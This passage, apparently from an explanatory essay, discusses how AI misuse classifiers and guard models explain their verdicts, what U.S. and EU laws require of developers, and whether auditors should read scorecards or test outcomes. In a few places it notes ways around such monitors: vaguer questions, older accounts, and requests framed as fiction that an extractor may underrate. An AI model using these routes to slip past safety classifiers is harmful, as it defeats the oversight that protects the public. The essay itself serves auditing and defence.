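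A masking test is better evidence. The researchers hid the words the guard had marked most confidently and classified the prompts again. The table shows F1 scores for two versions, each trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Words hidden | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | 87.97 |
| Top one | 66.11 | 83.91 |
| Top two | 50.31 | 80.15 |
| Top three | 37.80 | 77.68 |

On AEGIS2.0, the verdicts clearly depend on the marked words. On WildGuardMix, the guard usually reaches the same verdict without them, so something else in the prompt must also matter. Islam and Surdeanu conclude from the consistent drops that the explanations are faithful, which seems too strong for the second dataset. Removing a row from a scorecard changes the score by exactly the points printed in that row. But marked words have the advantage of letting a user see at once whether "kill" referred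 to a person or a computer process.

### Written rationales

Other guard models give their reasons in sentences. OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, *OMNIGUARD*, 2025) was trained on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, and outputs a verdict, the kinds of harm involved and a short critique. The critique can include context that no row on a scorecard covers, such as a photo of someone on a rooftop that makes the otherwise harmless message "I want to fly" alarming.

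To create the training critiques, the researchers gave larger models each example with its correct label and asked them to explain the label. OmniGuard then learned to produce both the label and the critique. It therefore learned to imitate justifications written for a known answer, and the training objective does not require its critiques to match how it reached its verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues describe the critique as an intermediate step in the decision, but they list it last in the output, after the verdict. If the model writes in that order, the critique can't have influenced the verdict. Even reasoning written before a verdict may have little effect on it, as Na found with another guard. An auditor should treat a written rationale as a claim about the conversation to check against the text, not as a record of how the classifier decided.

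### What AI laws ask for

Unlike lenders, AI companies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

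The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to publish any general restrictions on the use of their models and give people a way to contact them. A user could therefore ask about a refusal, but the developer wouldn't have to explain it.

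Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

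The audit checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements, including whether it follows its own safety framework. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor might therefore examine a classifier for biological weapons but would have little reason to examine one for keystroke recorders. If the framework commits the developer only to running a classifier, the auditor can confirm that it runs without estimating how much it misses. That check could still be valuable, since an audit might have caught that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

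None of the three laws requires a developer to tell a user why it refused a request. New York's law creates no right for users to sue, and neither does the Illinois law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. It requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to give specific reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. These must include the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. An AI company that suspends an account might owe the user this explanation if its service counts as hosting. The rule fits a refusal to answer one request less well, because the company hasn't removed anything the user stored.

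### Telling users and telling auditors

AI companies can therefore mostly decide how much to tell users. The strongest reason to tell them something is that most flagged users are innocent. On the invented card, about 34 of every 35 conversations that score 164 points are benign. A user who learns that an earlier flag counted against them can dispute it, and that flag may well have been a mistake.

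The remaining user in 35, the attacker, also benefits, and can respond by asking vaguer questions or buying an older account. Lenders may name a factor without saying how it affected the score, but doing the same here would barely slow an attacker, who can guess that more specific requests look riskier.

The operator could give users only the reasons that are hard to exploit. For example, it might mention earlier flags but describe a problem with the text only by its subject, such as cybersecurity. This would break the lenders' rule against leaving out a principal reason, and users would never find out if the extractor had misread their request. Letting users appeal to a reviewer who can see all the reason codes would partly solve this, though attackers would appeal too.

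Auditors can see the exact points with much less risk. The Illinois General Assembly gives them access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make them work on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. A scorecard suits these conditions because an auditor can read the whole model in one visit.

Estimating missed harm is harder under this arrangement. The auditor would have to read conversations from people who have done nothing suspicious, and the audit clause doesn't specifically mention user conversations. Some customers' conversations may no longer exist. The public also has to trust an auditor who is chosen and paid by the developer and may want to be hired again next year.

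### Readable weights or outcome tests

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that always matched an opaque model's predictions could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin also argued that opaque models often aren't more accurate than readable ones on structured data with meaningful predictors. The HELOC comparison, which Rudin co-wrote, supports this for credit.

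Conversations become structured data only after an extractor rates them, and the extractor is usually opaque. A misuse scorecard therefore follows Rudin's advice only in its final step.

The usual reply is that results matter more than readability. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. The Federal Reserve guidance mentions measures of interpretability as one way to assess a model's design, but it treats comparison with real outcomes as a separate part of validation, so a bank couldn't skip that comparison just because a model was easy to read.

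When harm is rare, outcome tests can easily miss a serious fault. Suppose a builder gives Icelandic conversations −153 points because the sample contained no harmful ones. Anyone who reads the card will notice this within minutes. But a test on 1,000 harmful conversations would include only about two in Icelandic, and missing both would lower recall by 0.2 percentage points.

But reading the card can miss much larger faults. If the extractor gave the lowest rating to every request disguised as fiction, the points would still look sensible, but a red-teamer might find the problem in an afternoon. An auditor with time for only one kind of check should therefore test the system. A card with reasonable points may detect almost nothing, while a classifier that catches most attacks with few false alarms is useful even if nobody can read it. A scorecard takes perhaps an hour to read, though, so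 an auditor would rarely have to choose between reading and testing.
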